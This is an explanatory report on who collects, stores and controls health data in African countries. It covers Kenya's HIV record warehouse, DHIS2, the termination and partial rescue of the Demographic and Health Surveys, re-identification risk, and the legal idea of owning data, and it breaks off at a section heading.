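# Who Controls Health Data in Africa: External Collection and Community Ownership

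## What health data is and who can control it

Health data is information about people's health and the care they receive, such as a blood pressure reading, an HIV test result, or the number of malaria cases a clinic treated in March. *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test* (Munga and Mosero, 2026) quotes the World Health Organization's definition, which covers any raw number or measurement that relates directly to a person's health or to the services they receive. Ministries use such data to decide where to send drugs and nurses. Researchers also use it, and companies that build AI systems increasingly do too.

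In many African countries, external organisations (bodies based outside the country where the data originates, such as aid agencies, foundations, research funders and technology companies) pay for much of the health data collection and often supply the software and servers. This arrangement became an open dispute around the turn of 2026. Twenty-two African countries signed health agreements with the United States within three months. Kenya's High Court halted the first agreement after a petitioner argued that it gave a foreign government broad access to sensitive records, and Zimbabwe rejected its own agreement over data sharing. Much of the dispute is about who "controls" the data, a word people use for several different powers.

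### Kinds of health data

Clinics and health workers produce routine health data during ordinary care. In Tanzania, according to *Neonatal indicator data in Tanzania District Health Information System*, ward staff write each event in a paper register, tally the entries and fill in a monthly summary. An officer at the district, or at the facility if it has the means, types the summary into DHIS2, a free web-based reporting system from the University of Oslo, which aggregates the figures up to the national level. According to *Beyond Training* (Ikoona, Namulemo and colleagues, 2026), more than 40 African countries reportedly run DHIS2.

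Registers leave out everyone who never reaches a clinic. Household surveys fill that gap by sending interviewers to a random sample of homes to ask the same questions. The best known are the Demographic and Health Surveys. Household surveys give a good picture of a whole population at one moment, but they cannot show what later happened to any one person. Kenya runs its large surveys only about every five years.

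Outbreak surveillance needs speed above all. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, Sierra Leone built a reporting system on DHIS2 with help from the WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The completeness of weekly reports rose from 68% in 2015 to above 98% in 2023, according to the country's own figures, and Ikoona and colleagues advise readers to keep that source in mind.

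Research produces other kinds of health data. A cohort study follows the same people for years, and a biobank stores their blood, tissue or DNA for later research. Laboratories can use these samples to read a person's genome, or the genome of a virus or bacterium that infected them. The largest African example is H3Africa, a $176 million programme on the genetics of disease funded by the US National Institutes of Health and the British foundation Wellcome. Panji, Ras and colleagues (2026) report in *Unleashing potential* that most funders encourage researchers in Africa to deposit their data in repositories in the global North, such as the European Genome-phenome Archive, because those have the equipment and experience. Three of the 128 repositories that hold a particular international certificate of trustworthiness are in Africa.

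Apps and AI tools are the newest source of health data. A symptom checker or health chatbot can log what a user types and send it to the company that runs the tool without involving a clinic or ministry. Ikoona and colleagues observe that AI tools for outbreak detection and clinical decisions often reach African health systems before governments have written rules on consent or sending the data abroad.

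### One clinic visit

A woman with HIV comes to a clinic in western Kenya to collect her antiretroviral drugs, which suppress the virus as long as she keeps taking them. Kenya's HIV programme is not a typical example, because it has far better electronic records than most, but the route its data takes from patient to database is well documented.

A health worker records a patient's visit on the "green card", a Ministry of Health form, or types it into KenyaEMR, the electronic record system. A clinic new to the system must at first do both, according to *The impact of routine data quality assessments on electronic medical record data*. The ministry led the introduction of KenyaEMR with money from PEPFAR, the US government's global HIV programme. I-TECH, a training organisation also funded by PEPFAR, supported the system at 341 facilities between 2012 and 2014. At this point the record contains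 the patient's name, birth date and diagnosis, and clinic staff can copy it. In some places, the charity, university or hospital group that supports HIV clinics in the area can copy it too, because one such partner can run a single installation of the software for many facilities. The patient can refuse to answer questions, or stay away and lose her treatment.

At the end of the month, staff count the visits and report totals to the national DHIS2 database. According to Health Data Collaborative's *Kenya Marketplace Poster HIS Status and Priorities* (2023), the sub-county office enters the paper forms where a clinic has no internet, and county and national officials only view and use the figures. The woman is now counted in aggregate data, which gives totals and rates for a facility, district or country but has no record for any single person. Anyone who receives the table can copy it with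 little harm to her. The clinic has no real power to refuse to report, because both ministries and donors such as PEPFAR require facilities to report set indicators, as described in *Identifying barriers and facilitators in HIV-indicator reporting for different health facility performances*.

Her individual record takes a separate route. *Leveraging electronic medical records for HIV testing, care, and treatment programming* (Ndisha, Hassan and colleagues, 2023) describes software that runs alongside the clinic's record system, removes names and other direct identifiers, and sends the records each month over an encrypted connection to a national data warehouse. By the end of 2020 the warehouse held records from 1,516 facilities and about 4.8 million people. Fewer than half of Kenya's HIV treatment sites took part, but they accounted for some 77% of patients on treatment. Individual records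 without direct identifiers are called de-identified data. Unlike totals, they let the programme follow one patient for years.

Nobody asked the patients for consent to this upload, on the grounds that the data came from routine care and served to evaluate the national programme. A Kenyan ethics committee approved the project as non-research, while the CDC's review classed it as research in which CDC staff had no access to identifiable data. The ministry manages the warehouse and could refuse a request for its contents. However, Ndisha and colleagues direct requests to the paper's corresponding author at a CDC email address, so a Kenyan scientist who wanted the data would have begun by writing to an American agency. The contact address is only weak evidence of who decides on access.

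PEPFAR also publishes results from the facilities it supports on its own dashboard, and in this case the funder can refuse to release them. Kates, Rouw and Nandakumar (2026) report in *What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data* that the dashboard disappeared in early 2025 and came back without that year's programme results. In April 2026 the State Department released figures for one quarter. PEPFAR had meanwhile made several indicators optional and stopped collecting counts of prisoners, men who have sex with men and other high-risk groups reached with prevention. A fall in some of the remaining numbers may therefore mean fewer services or just less reporting. The full-year figures in amfAR's *PEPFAR Program Status* are public only because PEPFAR accidentally released them in January 2026.

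### Linking records back to people

In most jurisdictions, the holder of health data may disclose it for secondary purposes without the patient's consent once it is de-identified, which includes removing names, according to *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011). A secondary purpose is any purpose other than the one the data was collected for. For example, a record made to treat a patient may later help to evaluate a drug, price an insurance policy or train an AI model.

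Removing names from health records does not always hide whose they are. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* retells the well-known 1997 case of William Weld, governor of Massachusetts, whose medical records were identified by matching health plan records to the voter roll. Both lists contained postcodes, full birth dates and sex, and the voter roll also contained names. Using only two-digit postcodes and years of birth would have prevented the match.

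The Kenyan warehouse has to match records from different clinics, but patients do not reliably carry one health number between them. The software therefore builds a key for each patient from sex, a code for the sound of the first name, another for the sound of the surname, and the full date of birth. For an invented Mary Otieno, born on 4 March 1988, the parts would be roughly F, M600, ATN and 19880304. The key lets a computer recognise two records as probably the same woman's, which makes the warehouse useful for long-term care. However, anyone with a list of names and birth dates could work out the same key, and Ndisha and colleagues do not state whether the software scrambles it before upload.

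Munga and Mosero write that health datasets can often be re-identified, citing a review by El Emam and colleagues. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* gives a much less alarming account of the published attacks. It lists six on health data, mostly by researchers showing that re-identification was possible, and most of them on data that fell short of existing standards. The only attack on properly de-identified data succeeded for about one record in 7,700 (0.00013). No one has published a re-identification method that works where the host blocks other datasets and admits only vetted analysts.

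That is good reason to think a guarded warehouse is safer than the Weld story suggests. It is weaker evidence about the safety of copies that leave the warehouse, and a company or police force that matched records would be unlikely to publish the fact. Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2026), in *Health Data Protection and Governance Under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*, identify genomes and records that follow people over time as the growing risks. They also ask for safeguards on aggregate data, which can identify people when the totals are small. Wajir County, in Kenya's north-east, had 0.02% of the country's 1,219,276 people on HIV treatment in 2020, or about 240 people. If that total were split by clinic, sex and age group, some cells would hold one person, whom a neighbour might recognise.

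### From records to a model

Records like hers may end up as training data, the examples from which an AI model learns. "Learning" here means finding patterns that link some facts in a record to an outcome. Salami, Koech and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of First and Multiple Antiretroviral Therapy Interruptions*, used the de-identified records of 621,115 Kenyan patients to try to predict who would stop treatment, which they defined as collecting no drugs and having no clinical contact for more than 28 days after the expected date. They trained several algorithms on records from four fifths of the patients and tested them on the rest.

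A decision tree performed best. It repeatedly splits patients into groups using the question that best separates those who stopped treatment early from those who did not, such as whether they received one month of pills at a time or six. For patients it had not seen, it correctly predicted which of two people would stop first about 81% of the time, compared with 79% for an older statistical method and 50% for guessing. How many months of pills patients received at a time was the strongest predictor of a first interruption. The researchers left out people who stopped treatment and never came back, so the model's patterns come only from those who stayed or returned.

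The researchers did not need written consent because the records were de-identified before the team received them, and patients had no chance to refuse. The finished decision tree is a list of questions and numbers that anyone can copy to another clinic without the underlying records. An organization that had access to the records only once could therefore keep using the model after that access ended. Aggregate data would not have been enough to build the model, because predicting what a person will do requires data on individual people.

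Patients may still benefit from it. KenyaEMR already includes a simpler model that gives patients a risk score, so the woman's next visit could prompt a call before she drops out. *Machine Learning in HIV Care and Antiretroviral Therapy* reports that after Nigeria put such a model into its national record system, the share of patients whose treatment was interrupted fell from 58.6% to 14.2%. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in care could account for part of the fall.

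### Six roles inside "control"

Control of health data divides into six roles between the green card and the model, and in Kenya's HIV records a different body can hold each one. Kenya HMIS's *From Data Collection to Data Use*, the consulting firm Palladium's account of its own work, credits the CDC with funding the work and names Kenya's Digital Health Agency, a state body, as custodian of the country's digital health systems. *Cloud push to keep patient data local reaches thousands of health facilities* (Njaaga, 2026) reports that Palladium runs the record system, now in more than 2,300 facilities, on Amazon equipment inside Kenya.

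| Role | What it involves | Kenya's HIV records |
|---|---|---|
| Paying | Money for staff, software and servers | US CDC |
| Designing the questions | Choosing what forms ask and which totals count | The health ministry's AIDS programme, which issues the green card |
| Gathering | Seeing the patient and making the record | The clinic |
| Storing | Running the machines and backups | Palladium, on Amazon equipment |
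| Deciding on access | Granting or refusing requests | Digital Health Agency, as custodian |
| Benefiting | Better care, publications, products, income | Patients, and researchers at universities such as Maryland |

In practice, the division is less clear. PEPFAR helps design the questions through its indicators, and part of the agency's role is only planned. Under their *Cooperation Framework* (2025), which the High Court later halted, the U.S. and Kenyan governments still had to work out how to hand KenyaEMR over to the agency.

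A state can store health data and still be unable to access all of it or maintain the systems that hold it. After the United States suspended aid in 2025, the ministry assured Kenyans that HIV data was on its own servers, open only to authorised staff. But according to The Star's *Why Duale wants health data moved to local servers* (2025), officials in the HIV programme said they still lacked full access to systems supported by USAID, the US aid agency. A ministry report also described gaps in platform maintenance since donor funding shrank. Maleche and colleagues think legal ownership, too, may prove merely symbolic without the means to check how others use the data.

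### Who counts as the community

Many proposals would move some of these roles to "the community", a term with at least four meanings. It can mean a village or district, whose residents share a clinic and a reputation. It can mean a patient group, such as people living with HIV, who are spread across the country and often don't want their neighbours to know they belong to it. It can mean an ethnic or indigenous group, whose members may share ancestry that a genome study describes and may live on both sides of a border. Governments usually use it to mean the nation, represented by the ministry.

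Each meaning gives different people a say. The steering committee that Ndisha and colleagues describe for the Kenyan warehouse was to include patient representatives, the ministry, US agencies and the partners that support clinics. They mention no seat for the counties around Lake Victoria, where HIV prevalence is as high as 19% and a published ranking of counties affects even residents who have never had the virus. The nation cannot always represent the patients either, because in a country that criminalises sex between men, some patients may want their records kept from the government more than from anyone else.

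## Who collects health data in African countries

African nurses, clerks and interviewers gather most of the health data in their countries, whoever pays for it. Foreign organisations may pay for the work, choose the questions or keep the database, but they rarely send their own staff door to door. Their role varies a lot between monthly clinic reports, HIV programmes, household surveys and genome studies.

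### The main collectors

Health ministries and national statistics offices collect the most health data. Ministries rely on clinic staff, while statistics offices hire and train interviewers for censuses and household surveys. *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025), by the UN Statistical Commission's Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys, surveyed statistics offices in low- and middle-income countries about changes to their budgets since January 2025. Of the 22 offices that answered from sub-Saharan Africa, 19 had lost funding. The true share may be lower, because fewer than half of the region's offices replied and those with losses had more reason to. Among all the offices surveyed that reported cuts, including those outside Africa, 80% had lost money from international organisations and 71% from their own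 governments.

PEPFAR works through clinics and local partner organisations. US programmes have paid local staff to enter and analyse data, and PEPFAR keeps the figures in DATIM, its own worldwide database. The Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and Gavi, which finances vaccination, have both paid for countries to report on this work through their health ministries' own DHIS2 systems, according to their *Review of the HISP Model* (2023).

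The WHO mostly influences which questions appear on the forms. It publishes standard definitions and recommended indicators. The University of Oslo team behind DHIS2, a WHO collaborating centre since 2017, turns many of these into ready-made settings that a ministry can load into its system.

Research funders such as the US National Institutes of Health and Wellcome, which paid for H3Africa, give grants to projects in which African hospitals and universities recruit the participants. The funder and the lead researchers have usually settled the main questions before recruitment begins. *Towards Trusted and Equitable Health Security Partnerships* (Mveyange and Rwigi, 2026) cites research by the African Population and Health Research Center in Nairobi, where Mveyange works. In that research, African researchers often felt relegated to supporting roles in partnerships that followed donors' measures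 of success. The paper does not report how many researchers felt this way.

Some research institutes also run population surveillance sites called Health and Demographic Surveillance Systems. Local interviewers return to every household in a defined area year after year and record births, deaths and moves. The site at Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast, belongs to a research programme that the Kenya Medical Research Institute runs with Wellcome. These sites can date deaths accurately where nobody registers them, but one district cannot represent a whole country. *In the wake of USAID cuts* (Abdel Ghany, Nur and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the underused sources that could fill some of the gaps between national surveys.

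Foundations mostly provide funding, and a few provide a great deal. The Gates Foundation is now the largest donor to the Demographic and Health Surveys, and DHIS2 (2025) also lists it among the investors and partners at the software's annual funding meeting. Technology companies, not all of them foreign, build and host systems. Mveyange and Rwigi report that Safaricom, the Kenyan telecoms company, has committed $800 million over ten years to Kenya's national health information exchange, which is meant to let different record systems exchange data.

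The table shows the usual arrangement of the six roles for four common kinds of collection. Individual countries and projects depart from it.

| | Clinic reports in DHIS2 | PEPFAR's HIV figures | Demographic and Health Surveys, until 2025 | International research projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | Ministry and donors | US government | US government, other donors and the country | Foreign research funders |
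| Designing the questions | Ministry, with WHO and donor indicators | PEPFAR | ICF after international consultation, with national additions | Lead researchers and funders |
| Gathering | Clinic and district staff | Staff of clinics and local partners | National statistics office or another state agency | African hospitals and universities |
| Storing | Ministry, or a host it chooses | US government | ICF | Often repositories in the global North |
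| Deciding on access | Ministry, within agreements it has signed | US State Department | ICF | The project's committee or the repository |
| Benefiting | Health planners and donors | HIV programmes and US officials | Ministries, UN agencies and researchers | Researchers, and sometimes patients later |

### DHIS2, the software many ministries run themselves

DHIS2 began as a research project in South Africa in 1994, just after the end of apartheid. The University of Oslo now coordinates its development, and 24 affiliated groups, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, train and support the ministries that use it. In 2011 Kenya became the first country in sub-Saharan Africa to put its national system online. By 2025, 133 countries were using DHIS2, according to DHIS2's *HISP Centre releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

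A ministry downloads DHIS2 for free and installs it on a server that it owns or rents. It then enters its clinics, grouped by district and region, and a list of things to count, such as first doses of measles vaccine. The software totals the clinics' monthly numbers for each district and region and divides them by population figures to give rates, so an official in the capital can see, for example, that one district has vaccinated 60% of its infants and its neighbour 90%. Some countries also use DHIS2 for individual patient records.

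Each country has its own copy of the DHIS2 software and its own database. According to DHIS2, the Oslo team cannot see a country's data unless the country lets it in, for example to fix a fault, and the ministry chooses where to store the data. Funders may still receive data, but under agreements with the country. The licence allows anyone to use and change the code, so a ministry could keep its system running if the Oslo team stopped work, although it would have to find someone else to fix security flaws.

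The team in Oslo still has some control over the software because it coordinates the list of planned features. The team gets most of its funding from development agencies and foundations, and has begun to ask user countries for a fee, partly so that the cost appears in national budgets. A ministry may own its copy of the software but lack the money to pay the people who maintain it.

The American aid cuts of early 2025 tested how much local ownership matters. The Oslo centre asked its affiliated groups what had happened in their countries, and DHIS2's *Now is the time to invest in locally-owned health data systems* (2025) reports that all the national systems were still online. But in some places tuberculosis data collection stopped because US projects had paid the staff, and in others US agencies had paid for the entire core technical team. Kenya's ministry kept its DHIS2 system but suddenly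 lost access to the national electronic patient records system in March 2025.

A February 2025 poll by the Health Data Collaborative, a partnership of governments and aid organisations, had bleaker results than the Oslo survey. Respondents from 37 countries described only a third of their systems as fully operational. However, nine in ten worked outside government, so many were probably describing donor projects. The Oslo survey was informal, the software's developers ran it, and a system can be online while half the clinics have stopped reporting. The two results are still fairly consistent if national systems survived in a weakened state and many project systems did not survive.

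### Separate systems for separate diseases

Many of the systems that went offline belonged to vertical programmes. A vertical programme deals with one disease or service, such as HIV or vaccination, and has its own funder, staff, supplies and reports. A clinic may host several such programmes.

When a midwife sees a pregnant woman with HIV for a check-up and also tests her for malaria, she may have to enter the woman in an antenatal register, an HIV register and a laboratory log. At the end of the month, the same woman is counted in the totals for maternal health, HIV and malaria. If one programme groups women aged 15 to 24 and another groups those aged 15 to 19, the midwife has to go back through the register and count again. Each form is reasonable to the organisation that designed it, but the midwife has to fill in all of them.

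Ikoona and colleagues, who have worked on health data systems in several African countries, write that separate donor projects add to health workers' reporting burden and make the data harder to combine. They do not measure how many hours the extra reporting takes. Donor projects also draw trained data specialists away from ministries to better-resourced organisations, and project systems fall into disrepair when their grants end. In Ethiopia, which invested heavily in DHIS2, bringing the parallel systems together took much longer than building the national one because several ministries had to agree on common standards.

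The split was common in vaccination data. In 2018, only 7 of the 54 countries that Gavi supported had brought their vaccination data into the national routine system, according to Gavi's *Achieving immunisation impact through strengthened data systems*, the Oslo centre's account of its work with the alliance. The rest kept it elsewhere, often on paper or in spreadsheets.

Donors build their own systems partly so that they can collect the figures they need to answer to their legislatures without waiting for a ministry to change the national form. For years, PEPFAR published detailed quarterly results, including the numbers of people tested and treated, babies born with HIV, and patients whose treatment was suppressing the virus. Researchers, members of Congress and people living with HIV could use these results to check how the programme was doing.

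However, the funder can also close such a system by itself. DATIM and the public dashboard went offline in early 2025. Clinics in Africa kept collecting PEPFAR data, and the US government has since gathered and cleaned 24 months of it. But Think Global Health's *World AIDS Day* reported on 1 December 2026 that the government had formally published only one quarter, released in April 2026. The State Department told the publication that it did not plan to release the full data for World AIDS Day, despite a freedom of information request and a lawsuit.

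Donors and ministries have reduced the duplication in two ways. First, some donors now use DHIS2 for their own monitoring, which makes it easier to take figures from the national system instead of asking clinics for them again. This helps only if the donor also accepts the ministry's definitions, because DHIS2 databases with different forms are still separate systems. Second, Sierra Leone used its existing national surveillance system for new emergencies. According to Ikoona and colleagues, the public health agency used data from that system to coordinate its response to mpox and to a wave of addiction to kush, a synthetic drug, and did not build another.

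### How a Demographic and Health Survey works

Most low-income countries have relied on the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) for information on people who never reach a clinic. USAID funded the programme from 1984 and supported more than 400 surveys in over 90 countries, according to the Population Reference Bureau's meeting report *Collaborating for Action on the Future of Demographic and Health Surveys* (2025). ICF, an American consulting and technology company, ran the programme under contract.

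A survey usually began when a health ministry told the local USAID office, or another partner, that the next one was due. ICF supplied a standard questionnaire, which it revised about every five years after consulting users around the world. The national statistics office, or another state agency, then chose a random sample of 5,000 to 30,000 households and sent interviewers to them. ICF trained and advised the national team, checked the data and converted it to a common format that gives the same question the same label and codes in every country. Researchers could then register on ICF's website, describe their project and download the records for free.

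To estimate child mortality, interviewers ask each woman aged 15 to 49 to list every child she has given birth to, with the date of birth and, if the child died, the age at death. If women report 1,000 births and 60 of those children died before their fifth birthday, under-five mortality is about 60 per 1,000. The full calculation also includes children who are not yet five, counting them only for the ages they have already lived through. The method needs no death certificates, so it works in countries that register few deaths. It misses children whose mothers have died, and mothers may misremember dates.

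The questionnaire also reflects the programme's original purpose of tracking fertility. Abdel Ghany and colleagues point out that many countries now face heart disease and diabetes as well as infections, and need data on adults past childbearing age, whom the surveys have mostly left out. They argue that the programme, which the US government financed and a US company ran, did not always represent the interests of poorer countries.

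Between 2018 and 2024, USAID paid about 41% of the cost of the surveys, with other donors and the survey countries together contributing $1.46 for every dollar it invested. But USAID's money bought what every survey needed, including the standard tools, the expert help and the archive. That probably explains why its withdrawal stopped surveys in which other funders had a larger stake.

### What depended on the surveys

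The UN Population Division traced the sources behind its 2024 world population estimates. The Demographic and Health Surveys supplied 16% of the data on under-five mortality worldwide and 57% for the least developed countries, a UN category that includes most of the poorest countries in Africa, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). For the same countries, they supplied 48% of the data on adult mortality and 24% on fertility. In some countries, they supplied 80% to 90% of all the data used.

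These are shares of data points, so they do not show how wrong the estimates would be without the surveys. Losing a survey could matter little in a country with a good census and a working death register, but it matters most where nothing can replace it. Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* counts 24 countries for which the surveys were the only source behind the UN's estimates of deaths in pregnancy and childbirth. The surveys also gave outsiders an independent check on what governments reported about themselves.

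African governments have also used the results. The Gambia's 2019–20 survey found that 46% of women had experienced physical violence since the age of 15, and *A USAID-funded demographic survey is in peril* (Joshi, 2025) cites that finding as part of the reason for the country's ten-year gender policy. Rwanda used an analysis of its 2020 survey when it changed its education rules to let teenage mothers return to school. Kenya's 2022 survey informed plans that helped create special courts for gender-based violence.

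### The termination and the rescue

ICF's latest contract was to run from 2024 to 2029 and was worth $236.8 million, about $47 million a year. A freeze on US foreign aid interrupted the work in January 2025, and the government terminated the programme on 24 February. More than two dozen surveys stopped, according to *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* (Jerving, 2026). Other counts range from 23 to 25, depending on which surveys are counted as under way. In all, about 60 planned surveys were affected.

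Countries were at different stages when the halt came. Nigeria, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo had nearly final data and reports, and ICF sent them the files. South Africa was preparing its first such survey in a decade, with interviews to start in 2026. Its representative told PRB's meeting in May 2025 that this was unlikely without urgent help. In Zambia, Angola, Guinea, Ethiopia, Togo and Congo, other funders were already paying for some of ICF's assistance, and the work continued.

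ICF kept the archive's website running at its own expense, so registered users could still download data, but it approved no new users or projects and added no new surveys until the middle of the year. Some researchers began sharing datasets without permission. Abdel Ghany and colleagues warn that this may breach the rights of the national agencies and of the people interviewed, who agreed to answer on certain terms. They add that relying on personal contacts for data favours established researchers in rich countries over students and scholars in the countries surveyed.

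In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave ICF $39 million, a third of it from the chief executive's office, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The website reopened, interrupted surveys resumed, and new ones began in Nigeria and Kenya. By May 2026, 15 surveys were under way and six new datasets had come out within six months. ICF was also developing AI tools to speed up data processing and report writing.

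The rescued programme is smaller than the old one. *Written evidence* (Abdel Ghany, 2026), submitted to a committee of the UK Parliament, lists what was cut, including training for national staff, research on survey methods, and support for countries outside the priority group. ICF has paused its revision of the core questionnaire, so the questions on chronic disease that some countries want are unlikely to be added soon. The last contract had set up partnerships with research institutes in Malawi and Cameroon to bring more of the work to Africa, but these ended with the US funding.

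It is also unclear who is in charge of the data. Under the old arrangement, the countries owned the data, but ICF decided who could use it, and the user agreement did not mention the countries as owners. ICF now distributes the data assuming that its earlier agreements with governments still hold. The DHS Program's website describes ICF as a steward of a "global public good" and promises that the data will stay free. Abdel Ghany doubts that ICF has all the legal rights it assumes in its plans for the archive, and notes that no governing body has taken over the supervision under the USAID contract. In May 2026, ICF invited other organisations to host copies of the archive, which would at least reduce the risk of losing the data.

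### Comparable data and national control

Because one funder paid one contractor to run the surveys with one method everywhere, a student in Ibadan could compare child deaths in Niger and Nepal for free. The same arrangement meant that a decision in Washington, unrelated to the quality of the surveys and on which Congolese or Malian officials had no vote, could stop work in more than 20 countries at once.

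A UN survey of people who use the data found that they cared most about comparable indicators, and also valued wide coverage and free access to individual records. They did not rank country ownership among their top priorities. John Wilmoth, who heads the UN Population Division, suggested that ownership may matter more for keeping the surveys going than for using them. The answers probably also reflect who received the questionnaire. It went out through a large data archive and an international association of population researchers, so it reached people who analyse data for a living, few of whom have to find the money for a survey or defend its results to a cabinet.

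National statistics offices, which have to run the surveys, gave a similar answer. The UN task force heard from 31 offices that had carried out a DHS survey since 2015, 18 of them in sub-Saharan Africa. About 90% rated comparable questions and publicly available data as very or extremely valuable, and 87% said they had benefited from the technical help. It would therefore be wrong to say that foreigners imposed standard methods on unwilling countries. But even before the cuts, 42% of the offices had faced delays and 39% had struggled with money. Countries have also asked ICF to show them more clearly how it processes their data, work that has depended heavily on a few specialists. None of the task force's three questionnaires went to the households that answer the surveys.

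At a meeting in May 2026, Funmilola OlaOlorun, a researcher at the University of Ibadan, called the surveys a "gold standard" for her students. She said that Nigeria could no longer rely on donors to fund them and that governments needed the political will to pay for them. She saw the crisis as a chance to reset. She suggested keeping the same interviewers each year, which saves on training, and involving ministries from the planning stage so that they accept the results. Abdel Ghany and colleagues want countries to lead a cheaper programme, publish data on their own statistics offices' websites and keep further copies in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

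Some countries have already found other partners. The termination disrupted plans in Côte d'Ivoire, among other countries. In July 2026 its planning ministry and UNICEF were 37.8% of the way through collecting data for a survey that combines the DHS with UNICEF's own household survey, according to Connectionivoirienne's *Enquête démographique et de santé (EDS-MICS 2026)* (2026). Ghana is trying to strengthen its routine data to fill part of the gap.

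Mexico has full national control of its demographic and health survey. It has run the survey without the programme's support since 1987, and government departments help design it and use the results. Researchers can compare the main indicators with those of other countries, but they cannot get the individual records in the common format. Mexico is also far richer than most countries that depend on the surveys. If every country ran its own survey, the better-funded ones would continue, but the poorest, where the surveys supply the most data, would be the most likely to stop.

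Under the UN task force's plan, set out in the Inter-Secretariat Working Group on Household Surveys' *Securing the future of demographic and health data*, every country would measure an agreed list of priority indicators in the same way and decide on the rest itself. The plan also includes pooled funding and more exchange of expertise between countries in the global South. Participants at PRB's 2025 meeting had proposed something similar, and some wanted to avoid a coordinating body in the global North. Choosing the list will be hard, because each indicator that UN agencies need for comparison takes up interview time that a ministry might prefer to use for questions about diabetes or road accidents.

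Finding the money may be even harder. The task force will report to the UN Statistical Commission, the annual meeting of the world's chief statisticians, in March 2027. The Gates grant ends in June 2028, so governments and donors will have about 15 months to agree on a new arrangement and fund it. Jacob Adetunji of the Gates Foundation said in May 2026 that the foundation had had limited success in attracting other donors and that he did not know what the result would be.

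## What it would mean to own health data

Under the old arrangement for the Demographic and Health Surveys, countries owned their data but ICF decided who could use it. That kind of ownership gives a ministry very little power over the data. Data ownership usually means a stronger claim to decide who may use data, to exclude others and to profit from it, whether or not the law treats data as property. People who want patients, communities or African states to own health data do not always say which of these powers they mean, and some are much easier to secure than others.

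### The parts of ownership

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights, because an owner can give some away and keep the rest. A landlord, for example, lets a tenant use a house but keeps the right to sell it. In *Ownership of Personal Information?*, Donrich Thaldar (2025) lists the rights an owner has under South African law, such as using a thing, keeping what it earns and reclaiming it from others. Five rights matter most for health data, and all of them are harder to apply to data than to a physical object such as a bicycle.

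| Right | A bicycle | A patient's record |
|---|---|---|
| Use | One person rides it at a time | A nurse, a statistician and a company can use copies at once |
| Exclude | A lock keeps others off | The lock works until the first copy leaves |
| Transfer | The seller no longer has it | The seller can keep a copy |
| Profit | The owner can rent it out | One record earns almost nothing; thousands together may earn a lot |
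| Destroy | Scrapping it ends the matter | Deleting one copy leaves the others |

Of the rights that come with ownership, the right to exclude others is weakened most when the property is health data. An owner who recovers a stolen bicycle has taken it away from the thief, but a clinic that recovers a stolen file cannot know whether the thief kept a copy, and it cannot take back what someone has already learned from the file.

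A health record also concerns people other than the patient. A pregnant woman's HIV test result matters for her baby's treatment and perhaps her partner's health. The clinic needs it to care for her, and the ministry needs to count it. If each of them had an owner's right to exclude others, any one could stop the rest from using the record. If each could destroy it, the mother might erase something her child's doctor needs later.

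### Five claims on a set of X-rays

Suppose a public hospital has 50,000 chest X-rays. A foreign foundation pays the hospital's radiologists to mark which ones show signs of tuberculosis. Staff remove the patients' names, and a company asks for a copy to train an AI model that reads X-rays.

The patients can say that the images show their bodies and that they agreed to an X-ray to get treatment. Many people share this intuition. *Attitudes of Longitudinal Study Participants and Members of the Public* (2026) reports a survey in which more respondents named the participants as owners of research data than anyone else. The researchers note that participants rarely own such data legally and that funders usually do. But one image is worth almost nothing to the company, and with the names removed, the hospital may be unable to find a particular woman's image. To let all 50,000 patients refuse,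 the hospital would first have to trace them.

The surrounding community has a different reason to want a say over the data. If many of the patients are miners, a model or a published study could mark the whole town as a tuberculosis risk, and employers might turn away people who have never had an X-ray. But a hospital's patients may come from many towns, no single body speaks for them, and some patients would not want their neighbours involved.

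The hospital's case for owning the images is that it made them, stores them and answers for mistakes. However, it made them while providing care that taxpayers funded, and a hospital short of money has a reason to sell cheaply. Its legal claim may also be weak. Strydom and colleagues write in *A data management plan for the NESHIE observational study* that neither a hospital site nor a research project can hold ownership rights. Their South African study of newborns therefore assigns ownership of its data to the lead researcher, Michael Pepper, and the hospitals that recruit the families own none of it.

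The radiologists can base a claim on their skilled work, because without it the company's model could not learn which images show tuberculosis. But the foundation paid for that work, and the labels are useless without the images. A more modest claim would be a right of first use, which lets the people who create data work on it for a while before others can. *A pathway to strengthening open science* (Gooden, 2024) traces the idea to a British agreement on open research data, and argues that South Africa's ethics guidelines should leave it out because rules on open data do not usually include it.

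The state has a claim to own health data because it funds public hospitals, can bargain for all of them at once, and runs the tuberculosis programme. But it also runs the police and the immigration service, and patients who trust their doctor may not trust the government with their data.

None of these claims justifies the whole bundle of rights. The hospital has the best case for keeping the images and refusing requests for them, because it needs the images for care and can be held to account. The patients have the best case for forbidding attempts to identify them. The right to profit is the hardest to assign, because the model depends on the images, the labels, the foundation's money and the company's engineers.

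### What data protection law grants instead

Most legal systems that protect personal data give people rights over information about them without making them its owners. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) took full effect in 2021 and resembles laws in the European Union, Kenya and Nigeria. Under the Act, a patient can find out whether a hospital holds information about her and ask to see it. She can also ask the hospital to correct or delete it where necessary, object on reasonable grounds to what the hospital does with it, complain to a regulator and sue.

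These rights differ from ownership. She cannot sell them or leave them to her children, and they give her no share of any profit. She can object only on reasonable grounds, so she has no veto. Researchers can often reuse her data without asking, provided they do not publish it in a form that identifies her. *Ownership of personal information under South African law* (Msibi, 2025) concludes that people in South Africa, the European Union and California control their information but do not own it, and that control can fall short when someone misuses the data. These laws also aim to help information move, and according to *Property rights in personal information* (Fransman, 2024), they therefore encourage companies to treat it as an asset.

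The largest gap is in de-identified records, because POPIA no longer applies to them. Removing names is not legally enough if someone could foreseeably link the record back to the patient. But if the hospital de-identifies an X-ray properly, the patient loses her rights under POPIA over the version the company wants.

### The South African dispute over property

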